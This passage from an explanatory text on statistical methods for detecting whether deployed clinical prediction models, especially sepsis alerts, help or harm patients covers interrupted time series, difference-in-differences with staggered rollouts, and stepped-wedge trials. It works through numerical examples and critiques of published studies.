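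To find out whether a model's own predictions are causing a shift, somebody has to vary the predictions, as in the coin-toss test described earlier. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary drift detectors can't separate such shifts from others. The paper's method replaces some of the model's predictions with labels that follow a fixed pattern, swaps the labels after a set period, and checks whether the kinds of cases that arrive change along with the labels. In simulations with 100,000 cases each, it detected strong feedback reliably, but weak feedback only when each period was long enough. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs that had no feedback. It also became less able to detect feedback as the deployed model handled a larger share of the cases.

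## Interrupted time series

The control charts in the previous section compare each month's deaths with a fixed expected number, so they can't show whether mortality was already rising before the hospital deployed its model. In an *interrupted time series*, the analyst fits a line to the monthly figures from before deployment to capture any earlier trend, extends it past the deployment date and compares it with the figures that followed. The extended line is an estimate of R₀(t), the mortality the hospital would have had without the model.

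*RITS*, a paper describing software for these analyses, points out that the simpler method of comparing the average before deployment with the average after it ignores trends that had already begun. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* reanalyses data from a project to improve ambulance care, originally studied with an ordinary regression over time. The reanalysis fitted separate lines to the periods before and after the project began. It found too little evidence of an effect on stroke care, though an important effect on heart attack care remained possible.

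### The equation

The usual method is *segmented regression*, which fits one straight line before deployment and another after it. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* gives the model as

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ,

where Yₜ is mortality in month t, T is the time of deployment, Dₜ is 0 before deployment and 1 after it, and εₜ is whatever the lines leave unexplained. The coefficients are:

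- β₀, mortality at the start of the series
- β₁, the monthly rise or fall before deployment
- β₂, the *level change*, an immediate jump or drop at deployment
- β₃, the *slope change*, the difference between the monthly rise after deployment and the monthly rise before it

The estimated effect k months after deployment is β₂ + β₃k. Suppose the sepsis hospital has records for the 24 months before deployment. In the worked case, mortality was steady at 10.0% over those months and did not jump at deployment, so β₂ is 0. β₃ is 0.05 points a month, so the estimated effect after 24 months is an increase of 1.2 points. In the fading-benefit history, mortality was 12.0% before deployment, β₂ is −2.0 points and β₃ is again 0.05. The estimated effect after 24 months is −2.0 + 1.2 = −0.8 points, so mortality is still lower than it would have been without the model.

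These figures measure the model's effect only if the old trend would have continued without it. If patients had been getting sicker since well before deployment, β₁ would capture the rise and the analyst would not attribute it to the model. But a rise that occurred because patients began to get sicker in the month of deployment would appear in β₃, just as it would if the model had caused it.

A small difference in notation can also produce a badly wrong answer. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) uses a version of the equation that multiplies the last term by time since the start of the study instead of time since deployment. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* notes that the two common versions look alike. Both fit the same lines, but in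 the 2016 version β₂ is the gap between the two lines at the start of the study, long before the model existed, rather than the jump at deployment.

In the worked case, deployment comes after month 24, and the later line is 10 + 0.05(t − 24), which equals 8.8 + 0.05t. The second version of the equation therefore gives β₂ = 8.8 − 10 = −1.2. An analyst who read this as a level change would report that the model immediately cut mortality by 1.2 points, when in fact mortality did not jump at deployment and then rose. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* surveyed 153 studies of drug use and found 15 that misread the level change in this way. Only 60 studies reported their equation and explained its coefficients.

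### Choices that change the answer

Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend choosing the expected shape of the effect before looking at the outcome data: a change in level, a change in slope, both, a delayed change, or a temporary one. An analyst who tries several shapes and keeps the best fit is more likely to mistake chance variation for an effect. Their example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Earlier evidence suggested that the immediate danger of smoke to the heart passes quickly once exposure stops, so the analysis allowed only for a change in level. It found a drop of about 11% in hospital admissions for acute coronary events.

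The expected shape depends on how the deployed model might fail. A changed drug code that silences an alert at once should produce a jump, growing over-reliance should produce a slope, and a fading benefit should produce a drop followed by a slope. Leaving out the slope change in the last case would be a serious error. Suppose an analyst fits the fading-benefit history with only a level change, using 24 months on each side of deployment. The equation then has one slope for all four years, and the fit gives a rise of 0.025 points a month throughout and a lasting benefit of about 2.0 points. The analyst would conclude that mortality had been rising slowly for years and that the model was as useful as ever, although its benefit had shrunk to 0.8 points.

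Few hospitals switch everyone to a new model on one day. If staff take six months to start using it, a sudden effect spreads over those months and looks like a slope. The analyst can model the *phase-in period* as a gradual change or leave those months out. Leaving them out would give the sepsis hospital 18 useful months after deployment instead of 24, and the uncertainty in the slope change would grow by about 30%.

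Seasons matter most when the periods are short or unequal. Suppose sepsis mortality is 10.5% from October to March and 9.5% from April to September. A hospital that deploys a model on 1 October and compares the next six months with the previous twelve will find a rise of half a percentage point even if the model has no effect. Analysts can correct for this by estimating a separate level for each calendar month or by adding a smooth wave that repeats every year. Both methods need enough earlier years of data to estimate normal winter mortality.

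*Autocorrelation* means that neighbouring months resemble each other more than distant ones do. A bad flu season or a shortage of nurses lasts longer than a month, so one bad month makes the next more likely. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* writes the error as

εₜ = ρεₜ₋₁ + wₜ,

where ρ is the share of last month's error that carries over and wₜ is fresh noise. A run of bad months can then pass for a trend. With ρ = 0.3 and 24 months on each side, the true uncertainty in the slope change is about a third larger than an ordinary regression reports. A test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 14% of the time. Lopez Bernal and colleagues think that autocorrelation is rarely a problem in health data once the analyst has adjusted for season, but they want analysts to check every time.

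### How much data a slow change needs

The worked case shows how well the method would do under ideal conditions. Assume 24 months of data on each side, 1,000 patients a month, no seasons, no autocorrelation, and no variation apart from the luck of which patients die. With a true rate of 10%, monthly mortality then has a standard deviation of

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

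The standard error of a slope fitted to n monthly figures is that noise divided by √[n(n² − 1)/12]. For 24 months the divisor is about 34, which gives a standard error of 0.028 points a month. The slope change is the difference between two such slopes, so its standard error is √2 times larger, or about 0.040. The true slope change of 0.05 is 1.26 standard errors, but an estimate must reach 1.96 to be significant in the usual test. The hospital would have about a 24% chance of detecting the change.

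A crude comparison of average mortality before and after deployment would detect the rise much more often. Mortality averages 10.0% in the two years before deployment and 10.6% in the two years after. The standard error of the difference is 0.28 percentage points, so the expected z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) is about 2.2, and the hospital would find a significant rise about 60% of the time.

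But that test doesn't show when the rise began. A steady increase of 0.026 points a month, starting two years before deployment and continuing throughout, would produce the same gap between the two averages. Establishing that mortality started rising at deployment is harder than noticing that it rose, because it requires good estimates of the trends both before and after deployment.

The hospital can improve its chances with more data or stronger assumptions:

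| Months before | Months after | What the analyst allows for | Standard error of the slope change | Chance of detecting 0.05 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | Any earlier trend and a jump | 0.040 | 24% |
| 48 | 24 | Any earlier trend and a jump | 0.030 | 39% |
| 48 | 24 | Any earlier trend, no jump | 0.025 | 51% |
| 41 | 41 | Any earlier trend and a jump | 0.018 | 81% |
| 24 | 24 | No earlier trend, no jump | 0.017 | 83% |

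The last row uses the same data as the first, but the chance of detection rises from 24% to 83% because the analyst has assumed that mortality would otherwise have stayed flat, which is most of what the hospital wanted to find out.

Reaching 80% without that assumption takes nearly three and a half years of data on each side of deployment. By then the hospital would have had about 430 extra deaths, compared with 150 after two years. Counting deaths by week would not shorten the wait, because weekly rates are based on fewer patients and are correspondingly noisier. Longer records from before deployment help if the old trend was stable, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against including years when the trend was different.

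*The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives two measurements on each side of the interruption as the minimum for fitting both slopes, but detecting a slow harm takes far more. Lopez Bernal and colleagues set no fixed number of months, and say the method works best for outcomes that respond quickly or after a clearly defined delay. For this reason, they would have avoided using lung cancer to evaluate the smoking ban. The method is similarly ill-suited to a deployed model whose harm grows each month from an unknown starting date.

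Outcomes in real hospitals also vary more from month to month than chance alone would produce. Doubling the variance would lower the chance of detection in the first row from 24% to about 14%. A non-significant slope change in a series of this length is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Control series

A *control series* is an outcome or patient group that the model should not affect but that shares the other influences. The sepsis hospital might use patients with stomach bleeding. Many of the same staff treat them, and they compete for the same beds, but the sepsis model does not cover them.

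Suppose their mortality also starts to rise at deployment, by 0.03 points a month. Something that affects both groups, such as a shortage of nurses, is then a likely cause. The analyst can fit the equation to each group and subtract this group's slope change from that of the sepsis patients. This leaves 0.02 of the original 0.05 points a month for causes specific to sepsis, assuming that the shortage raises mortality equally in both groups.

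A rise in both series doesn't fully rule out the model as a cause. If sepsis alerts take up so much time that nurses neglect other patients, the model is harming the control patients too, and subtracting their rise would hide part of the damage. A flat control series is evidence against staffing and crowding as causes, but not against causes specific to sepsis, such as a new treatment guideline or a change in how staff code infections.

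A control series also adds noise. If the control group has as many patients as the sepsis group and the same death rate, the standard error of the remaining slope change rises from 0.040 to 0.056 points a month. The chance of detecting a slow harm that affects only the sepsis patients drops from 24% to 14%. A smaller control group lowers that chance further, unless the two groups share ups and downs that cancel out.

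Analysts sometimes test each group separately and report that the change was significant in one and not in the other. A small control group may have changed just as much without reaching significance, so analysts need to test the difference between the groups directly.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues mention two other ways to deal with unknown events around the date of deployment. One is to introduce the model at different places on different dates. The other is to withdraw it and see whether the change reverses, though outcomes might not recover straight away if hospital staff have lost skill.

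### Sepsis screening in four NHS trusts

In *Digital innovation in healthcare*, Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025) applied the method to about 718,000 hospital admissions between 2010 and early 2020 at four NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. Trust A introduced a paper checklist for sepsis in April 2016. In May 2016, Trust B introduced a digital alert based on the same published criteria as the checklist. Trust C introduced a different digital alert in April 2017. Trust D had no sepsis tool but introduced an electronic record system in March 2019.

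The alerts used fixed rules, not machine-learning models, applied to vital signs and, at Trust C, blood tests. The problem of attribution is the same, however, and few evaluations have followed sepsis alerts for as long.

The outcome was death in hospital within 30 days of admission. Honeyford and colleagues used a broad list of codes for bacterial infections that can lead to sepsis, because sepsis codes themselves are unreliable over time. Their control group was patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract and none of those infections.

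Before any adjustment, the odds of death were between 5% and 12% lower after the trusts introduced their tools. The next step was to allow for earlier trends. At Trust B the odds of death had already been falling by about 4% a year, and once the analysis took account of this, the tool no longer had a significant effect. The reductions at Trusts A and C remained significant. The researchers then adjusted for patients' age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses, and for the season and hour of admission:

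| Trust | What it introduced | Allowing for the earlier trend | Also adjusting for patients and admission times: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paper checklist | Significant fall | 0.93 (0.82–1.05), not significant |
| B | Digital alert | No significant change | 0.96 (0.88–1.05), not significant |
| C | Digital alert | Significant fall | 0.83 (0.75–0.91), significant |
| D | Record system only | – | 1.27 (1.01–1.61), significant rise |

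The paper's abstract refers to significant reductions at two of the three trusts, which is true only before adjustment for differences between patients. After adjustment, Trust A's reduction is no longer significant (p = 0.26). Its interval runs from an 18% reduction in the odds of death to a 5% increase, so its checklist may still have helped. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026), the team's later summary of the project, also reports a significant fall at only one trust after full adjustment.

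At Trusts A and B, the tool was associated with lower mortality among older patients but not younger ones. This difference is more credible than a pattern found by searching the data because the researchers had planned to compare age groups. However, it did not appear at Trust C.

The size of Trust C's effect is slightly uncertain, because the table's odds ratio means a 17% reduction but the text gives 14%. The timing is a bigger concern, because national guidance on coding sepsis changed in April 2017, the same month that Trust C introduced its alert. The later summary describes a dramatic jump in recorded sepsis at all the trusts that spring, which the researchers think is unlikely to reflect more actual sepsis. They chose the broad list of infection codes to avoid this problem, and it probably helps. But the number of patients with those codes was also growing, and the researchers say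 changes in coding could have added less severely ill patients to the group.

Honeyford and colleagues also use coding to explain the result at Trust D, where the odds of death rose by 27% after the record system arrived. They suggest that the system changed how staff recorded patients, and that the national guidance of April 2017 and April 2018 contributed. The guidance came out at least 11 months before the system, so it could have distorted the earlier trend but could not have caused a jump in March 2019. They do not distinguish a change in recording from possible harm to patients caused by a disruptive new system. If coding can raise the apparent odds of death that much at Trust D, even with the broad list, it could also account for some of the fall at Trust C.

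The Trust D result may in any case rest on faulty data. The 2025 paper lists 43,046 admissions in the 35 months before the record system and 67,064 in less than a year after it, which would mean monthly admissions more than quadrupled. The 2026 summary gives the second figure as 14,466, in line with the earlier rate, and leaves Trust D out of its table of time-series results. The 2025 table has another apparent error, since Trust A's deaths, ages and illness scores from before its checklist are identical to Trust C's from after its alert.

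Mortality among patients with digestive bleeding did not fall significantly when the trusts introduced the tools. This makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation for Trust C's result, but the researchers analysed the two groups separately and did not test the difference between them. This control group also cannot account for events specific to sepsis, and England had several. A national scheme began paying hospitals to screen for sepsis in emergency departments in 2015–16 and extended the payments to other wards in 2016–17, just as Trusts A and B introduced their tools. National guidelines published in 2016 recommended antibiotics within an hour for high-risk patients.

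Of the three studies discussed here, this one has the best data for detecting a slow worsening, with almost three years of follow-up at Trust C and almost four at Trusts A and B. At Trust C, mortality had been rising and began to fall after the alert was introduced. The slope did not change significantly at the other two trusts. But the paper reports slope changes as odds ratios per day, rounded to three decimal places, and all three appear as 1.000. In the worked case, mortality rises from 10.0% to 10.6% in the first year, which increases the odds by about 7%. That is an odds ratio of 1.0002 per day, which would also appear as 1.000. Readers therefore can't tell from the published table how large a gradual harm the data rule out.

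### Projected trends in San Diego and Palma

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluates COMPOSER, a neural network that alerts nurses to patients likely to develop sepsis within four hours. COMPOSER went live on 7 December 2022 in two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego. The study covers 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before that date and 1,152 in the 145 days after it.

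The researchers used a *Bayesian structural time series*, which lets the underlying level and slope of mortality drift from month to month instead of fitting a fixed straight line. It also adjusts for influences such as season, COVID-19 infection, how busy the department was and how ill the patients were. It uses the earlier data to generate many possible continuations of the series without the alert, and their spread shows how uncertain the projection is.

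| Deaths in hospital among patients with sepsis | |
|---|---|
| Before the alert | 10.3% |
| Projected after December 2022 without the alert | 11.4% (95% interval 9.8–13.0%) |
| Observed with the alert | 9.5% |

The estimated benefit is the difference between the last two rows, 1.9 points, or about 22 lives. The observed fall was only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance with this number of patients. More than half of the estimated benefit comes from a projected rise that did not happen. A rise was reasonable to expect because the follow-up period was mostly winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But the earlier data cover only two winters, both during the pandemic, and the first is incomplete.

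The alert may also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis. The study's definition requires a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to order both. The number of patients meeting the definition rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9, while deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day. If the extra patients had all been mild cases who survived, that alone would have lowered mortality from 10.3% to about 9.3%. But patients in the two periods had the same median severity score and median lactate, and winter could have brought in more patients with sepsis.

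Other results support a real effect. A larger share of patients received the full set of recommended treatments (53.4%, against a projected 48.4%), and patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor. But the fall in mortality was significant at only one of the two sites. Every emergency department in the system used the alert, so there was no comparison group from the same months.

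Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026) studied hospital costs, not deaths, in *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis*. Son Llàtzer Hospital in Palma, Spain, replaced a rule-based sepsis alert with a machine-learning model, BIAlert-Sepsis, in March 2019. The researchers had data on sepsis patients going back to 2011. They multiplied each patient's days in hospital by fixed daily prices, so changes in cost mainly reflect changes in length of stay and use of intensive care.

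Average cost per patient fell from €26,517 before the model to €24,630 afterwards, with the pandemic years excluded. That is a fall of 7%, yet the main adjusted analysis attributes a saving of 26% to the model. As in San Diego, much of the estimated benefit depends on a projected rise, because the analysis estimates that costs were otherwise growing by 4.7% a year. The same paper's segmented regression shows the opposite trend before deployment:

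| Change in average cost per patient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before the model, per quarter | −€129 | −€204 to −€54 |
| Jump when the model arrived | −€1,550 | −€3,125 to +€24 |
| Slope change after the model arrived, per quarter | +€116 | −€150 to +€382 |
| Jump at the start of COVID-19 | +€5,128 | +€1,962 to +€8,293 |
| Slope change after the pandemic, per quarter | −€2,050 | −€2,266 to −€1,834 |

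Costs were already falling by about 2% a year, which Giglio and colleagues attribute to the hospital's long-standing work on sepsis. The drop when the hospital introduced the model is of borderline significance. The steep fall after the pandemic coincided with both wider use of the model and the hospital's return to normal, and the researchers accept that they can't separate the two effects.

Neither study could have detected a slow harm. In the first five months of the worked case, mortality would average only 0.15 points higher than without the model. The interval around the San Diego estimate extends 1.6 points in each direction, about ten times that difference. A model whose benefit fades over two years would look excellent at that stage. Boussina and colleagues say that longer follow-up is needed to see whether the improvement lasts.

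The study followed the hospital in Palma for more than five years after deployment, but only the first 11 months came before the pandemic. The interval for the slope change over that period includes an increase of €382 a quarter, which would add up to about €1,500 per patient after a year. After those 11 months, the pandemic changed costs by more than three times the model's estimated effect. A similar hospital without the model would have gone through the same pandemic, but Giglio and colleagues could not find one with comparable cost data.

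## Staggered rollouts

In a *staggered rollout*, several hospitals introduce the same model on different dates. This provides the comparison that the Palma study lacked, because until the last hospital switches the model on, researchers can see how mortality is changing at hospitals without it.

### Two hospitals and two periods

Suppose hospital A deploys a sepsis model and hospital B does not:

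| | Mortality before | Mortality after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (model) | 10.0% | 11.2% | +1.2 |
| Hospital B (no model) | 9.0% | 9.7% | +0.7 |

*Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change at B from the change at A, which leaves 0.5 points as the estimated harm from the model. B's lower starting mortality doesn't affect the estimate, because the calculation uses only the changes.

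The subtraction is valid under *parallel trends*, the assumption that A's mortality would have changed by the same amount as B's if A had not deployed the model:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | hospital A] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | hospital B].

The left-hand side includes A's mortality in the second period without the model, which nobody observed. A bad flu season or a national change in coding doesn't violate the assumption if it affects both hospitals equally. But the assumption fails if an intensive care unit near A closes and its sickest patients go to A.

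Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. B's rate rose by 0.7 points, or 7.8%. The same proportional rise at A would be 0.78 points, which reduces the estimated harm from 0.5 points to 0.42. When two hospitals start at different rates, a shared trend can be equal in points or in proportion but not both, so the analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results.

This assumption makes the test more sensitive. If the worked case also includes a second hospital of the same size with no model, a comparison of two-year averages has about a 36% chance of detecting the harm, compared with 14% for the previous section's slope comparison with a control series. With five hospitals using the model and five without it, the chance is about 95%. These figures assume that trends are exactly parallel and that only chance makes the hospitals differ from month to month.

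### How the usual regression can turn harm into benefit

When there are many hospitals and many adoption dates, analysts have usually fitted a single regression to all the data:

Yₛₜ = αₛ + λₜ + βDₛₜ + εₛₜ.

Here αₛ is the usual level at site s, λₜ is the change shared by all sites in period t, and Dₛₜ is 1 if the site has the model in that period and 0 if not. Economists call this a *two-way fixed effects* regression and read β as the model's effect. The survey *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that in the textbook case with two periods, β is generally reliable even if the effect varies, but that this no longer holds with several periods and several adoption dates.

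An example in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) shows how badly these estimators can fail. Restated in terms of deaths, the example has two hospitals, three periods and no background trend. The early hospital adopts the model in period 2, and the harm there is 1 point in that period and 4 points in period 3. The late hospital adopts the model in period 3, and the harm there is 1 point.

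| Mortality | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early hospital | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| Late hospital | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model did harm in all three cases where a hospital used it, and the average harm was (1 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2 points. But the regression gives −0.5, which looks like a benefit.

With this layout, β is the average of two difference-in-differences. From period 1 to period 2, mortality rises by 1 point at the early hospital and stays the same at the late one, so this comparison is sound and gives +1. From period 2 to period 3, the late hospital adopts the model and its mortality rises by 1 point. The regression uses the early hospital as the control, although it already has the model and the model's harm there is growing. Mortality at the early hospital rises by 3 points, so the second comparison gives 1 − 3 = −2, and β is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5.

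The same result follows from the weight that each harm receives:

β = ½ × (late hospital, period 3) + 1 × (early hospital, period 2) − ½ × (early hospital, period 3)
= ½ × 1 + 1 × 1 − ½ × 4 = −0.5.

The weights add up to 1, but one of them is negative. The regression compares whether a hospital has the model in a given period with a prediction based only on the site and the period. The early hospital has the model in two-thirds of its periods, every hospital has it in period 3, and half of the six hospital-periods have it overall. The prediction for the early hospital in period 3 is therefore ⅔ + 1 − ½ = 7/6. The true value is 1, which is below the prediction, so the regression treats the early hospital in period 3 as a control and gives its effect a negative weight.

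Different histories of the model's effect give these results:

| History | Early hospital, period 2 | Early hospital, period 3 | Late hospital, period 3 | True average | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing harm | +1.0 | +4.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Constant harm | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Fading benefit | −2.0 | −0.8 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −2.6 |
| Benefit that turns into harm | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −2.0 |

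In the fading-benefit row, the estimated benefit is larger than any hospital ever had. The estimate rises as outcomes at the early hospital worsen in period 3, so the regression is most misleading for the kind of slow decline that an investigator is looking for. Random variation doesn't cause this error, so data from more patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

*Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that the negative weights in a staggered rollout are not a problem if each site's effect stays constant over time, even if effects differ between sites. It adds that constant effects are often implausible. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that negative weights are most likely for sites that have had the treatment longest and for periods when most sites have it. In a published economics dataset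 they reanalysed, 40% of the weights were negative.

They also suggest checking the result by dividing the size of β by the standard deviation of the weights, after scaling the weights to average 1. This gives the smallest spread in the true effects at which their average could have the opposite sign to β. In the growing-harm example it is 0.5 ÷ 1.87, or about 0.27 points. A model's effect could easily vary by that much, so an analyst who ran the check would know not to trust the apparent benefit.

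### Comparing only with sites not yet exposed

The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed how to split β into its underlying comparisons, so that an analyst can see how many use already-treated sites as controls. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) applies this method to US minimum-wage rises. Comparisons with states that had already raised their minimum wage lowered the overall estimate below what the sound comparisons gave.

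One fix is to drop those comparisons and use only sites that are still waiting as controls. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's estimator compares each site's change in the period when it adopts with the change over the same period at sites that are still untreated. In the two-hospital example, that leaves only the comparison from period 1 to period 2, which gives +1. The sign is now right, but in a staggered rollout this estimator measures only the effect in the period of adoption, so it would miss the growth from 1 point to 4.

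To detect a slow harm, the analyst needs a separate estimate of the model's effect for each *exposure time*, meaning how long a site has been using the model. Callaway and Sant'Anna describe a method in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). The analyst takes each group of sites that adopted on the same date and measures the change in its outcome from just before adoption to each later period. The analyst then subtracts the change over the same periods at sites without the model, and averages the results across groups at each exposure time.

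Suppose a third hospital never adopts the model and its mortality stays at 10%. The early hospital's mortality rose from 10% to 14% over the same two periods, so the harm after two periods of exposure is 4 points. Adding the third hospital to the ordinary regression would not have been enough to correct its estimate. The weights become ½, ½ and 0, and β is +1 because the 4-point harm gets the zero weight.

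Without the third hospital, no unexposed site remains in period 3. The analyst could still estimate the 4-point harm by assuming that the model has the same effect at both hospitals in the first period of use. Mortality at the late hospital rose by 1 point when it adopted the model, the same rise the model had caused at the early hospital in its first period. Under this assumption, background mortality did not change, and the model accounts for all 4 points at the early hospital. But the data would be the same if the model was harmless at the late hospital and influenza caused the rise there, in which case the early hospital's harm was only 3 points.

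Long-term harm is hard to measure with a staggered rollout because most health systems eventually give the model to every site, leaving none for comparison. Researchers can keep comparing sites when some never adopt the model, as happened with mammography software among 43 US facilities.

Averaging harm by time since adoption can also produce a false trend. Suppose three hospitals adopt the model one after another and a fourth never does. The model causes a constant 3 points of harm at the first hospital to adopt it and none at the other two. One period after adoption, the average harm across the three is 1 point. After two periods, only the two earliest adopters have data, and the average is 1.5. After three, only the earliest has data, and the average is 3. The harm seems to triple, although it has not changed at any hospital. The analyst can avoid this by averaging over the same hospitals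 throughout, but this means using fewer of them.

### Why matching trends before deployment prove little

Analysts usually defend the assumption of parallel trends by showing that the sites moved together before deployment. This test is weak when changes are slow. Suppose hospital A's mortality was already rising by 0.05 points a month relative to B's, for reasons unrelated to the model. Over two years, that trend alone would produce the 1.2-point rise in the worked case. But with 24 months of earlier data, the test would detect the difference in trends only about 24% of the time, the same as for the slope change in the previous section. The rest of the time, the analyst would report that the trends looked parallel and wrongly attribute the rise to the model.

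Trends that were parallel before deployment can also separate afterward. The assumption is about what would have happened after deployment without the model, so a test on earlier data cannot rule out a later change, such as a hospital losing its most experienced nurses the following spring. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille add that the standard form of the test is invalid when effects vary, and they propose a different one.

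The economists Rambachan and Roth suggest asking how far the trends would have to separate to change the conclusion. Suppose that before deployment, the gap between A and B never moved by more than 0.2 points from one half-year to the next. The analyst could assume that afterwards, influences other than the model moved it by no more than that. Leaving chance variation aside, the estimates for the worked case would be:

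| Time since deployment | Estimated harm | Largest drift from other causes | Range for the model's harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 12 months | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 24 months | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 2.0 |

The conclusion that the model did harm would hold unless the gap could drift by 0.3 points per half-year, which is 1.5 times the largest movement seen before. Waiting longer doesn't strengthen the conclusion in this example, because the possible drift accumulates as fast as the harm does.

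The assumption is least believable when hospitals choose their own dates. A hospital is more likely to buy a sepsis model after a bad year. If its mortality is normally 10.0%, rises to 11.5% by bad luck and then returns to normal, a comparison with a stable hospital will make it look as if the model cut mortality by 1.5 points. Economists call this pattern *Ashenfelter's dip*. Hospitals that expect to gain most may also adopt first, and the results for long exposure would then come from the most favourable sites.

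*Spillover* can also bias the estimate. Doctors who work at both hospitals may carry new habits from A to B, or B may receive patients whose treatment began at A. If half of the model's effect reaches the comparison hospital, the estimate is half the true effect.

### Stepped-wedge trials

Researchers can remove the problem of chosen dates by assigning start dates at random. In a *stepped-wedge trial*, every cluster (such as a ward or hospital) starts without the intervention, and all of them eventually get it, in random order. The design suits health systems that have already decided to introduce an intervention everywhere but can't do it all at once.

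Random order doesn't repair the regression, however. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, studied the usual analysis, which assumes that the intervention has its full effect at once and keeps it. They proved that the expected estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time, and that the longest exposure always gets a negative weight in the standard model. For a trial with six steps, in which half the variation in clusters' average results comes from lasting differences between them, their formula gives these weights:

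| Periods of exposure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

More than two-thirds of the weight is on the first period after the switch. Suppose each period lasts four months and the model's effect on mortality worsens by 0.2 points per period:

| History | Effect in first period | Effect in sixth period | True average | Expected estimate |
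|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing harm | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +0.16 |
| Fading benefit | −1.8 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.84 |
| Benefit that turns into harm | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.24 |

The model in the last row helps patients slightly for four months, makes no difference for the next four, and then does growing harm. A randomised trial with the usual analysis would be expected to find a benefit.

Kenny and colleagues recommend estimating a separate effect for each exposure time. Researchers choose in advance whether their main result will be the average of these effects or the effect at the longest exposure. In simulated trials with 24 clusters and seven time points, this approach gave unbiased estimates, while the usual analysis was severely biased whenever the effect changed over time. However, the approach gives less precise estimates, especially for the longest exposure, which only the earliest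 clusters reach. Researchers could assume that the effect levels off after a certain time and pool the later periods, but those looking for slow harm have no reason to assume that.

An easier improvement is to keep collecting data after every cluster has switched. Trials of this kind usually stop at that point, because later data add little if the effect is constant. One more period would let a second group of clusters reach what had been the longest exposure time. The method still assumes that the effect follows the same curve in every cluster, unless the analyst adds terms that let clusters differ.

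The same issue arises in trials that test several interventions at once. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) works out the bias for that case and applies constant and time-varying models to PONDER, a trial of predictions and nudges in the electronic health record.

### SCREEN: a sepsis alert in 45 Saudi wards

The largest test of this design on a sepsis alert is the SCREEN trial, which ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) describes how 45 wards were randomised into nine groups of five. After a two-month baseline period, one group switched on the alert at the start of each period. The alert used a fixed rule, not machine learning, and fired when a patient had at least two of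 fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. On wards still waiting, the software ran the same rule without showing staff the result, so the researchers could identify comparable patients on wards with and without the active alert.

The results, as Critical Care Reviews tabulates them, cover 60,055 patients:

| | With the alert | Without the alert | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
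|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital within 90 days | 937 of 29,442 (3.2%) | 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |

Before adjustment, the alert showed no benefit. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician's critique, argues that the trial should not change practice. It describes the unadjusted result as a 0.1-point reduction in mortality, but mortality was very slightly higher with the alert.

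The crude comparison is also unfair, because patients without the intervention in a stepped-wedge trial come mostly from the early months and patients with it mostly from the later ones, and here the COVID-19 pandemic began in between. COVID-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of patients with the alert and 5.2% of those without. The researchers had to adjust for this, and the entire estimated benefit comes from that adjustment. A relative risk of 0.85 implies that the patients with the alert would have had a mortality of about 3.7% without it, nearly a fifth higher than the mortality of the patients who did not have it. That is plausible in a pandemic, but the result depends on how well the model captures the pandemic's effects.

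The planned analysis included random effects for wards and periods, and fixed effects for the hospital and for whether the ward was treating COVID-19 patients. It had one term for the alert and none for exposure time, so it could not show whether the benefit grew, faded or reversed. Kenny and colleagues analysed a simpler model, in which a trial with SCREEN's planned layout and ward sizes would give negative weight to every exposure beyond the fifth period. The weights in SCREEN's own model would be different.

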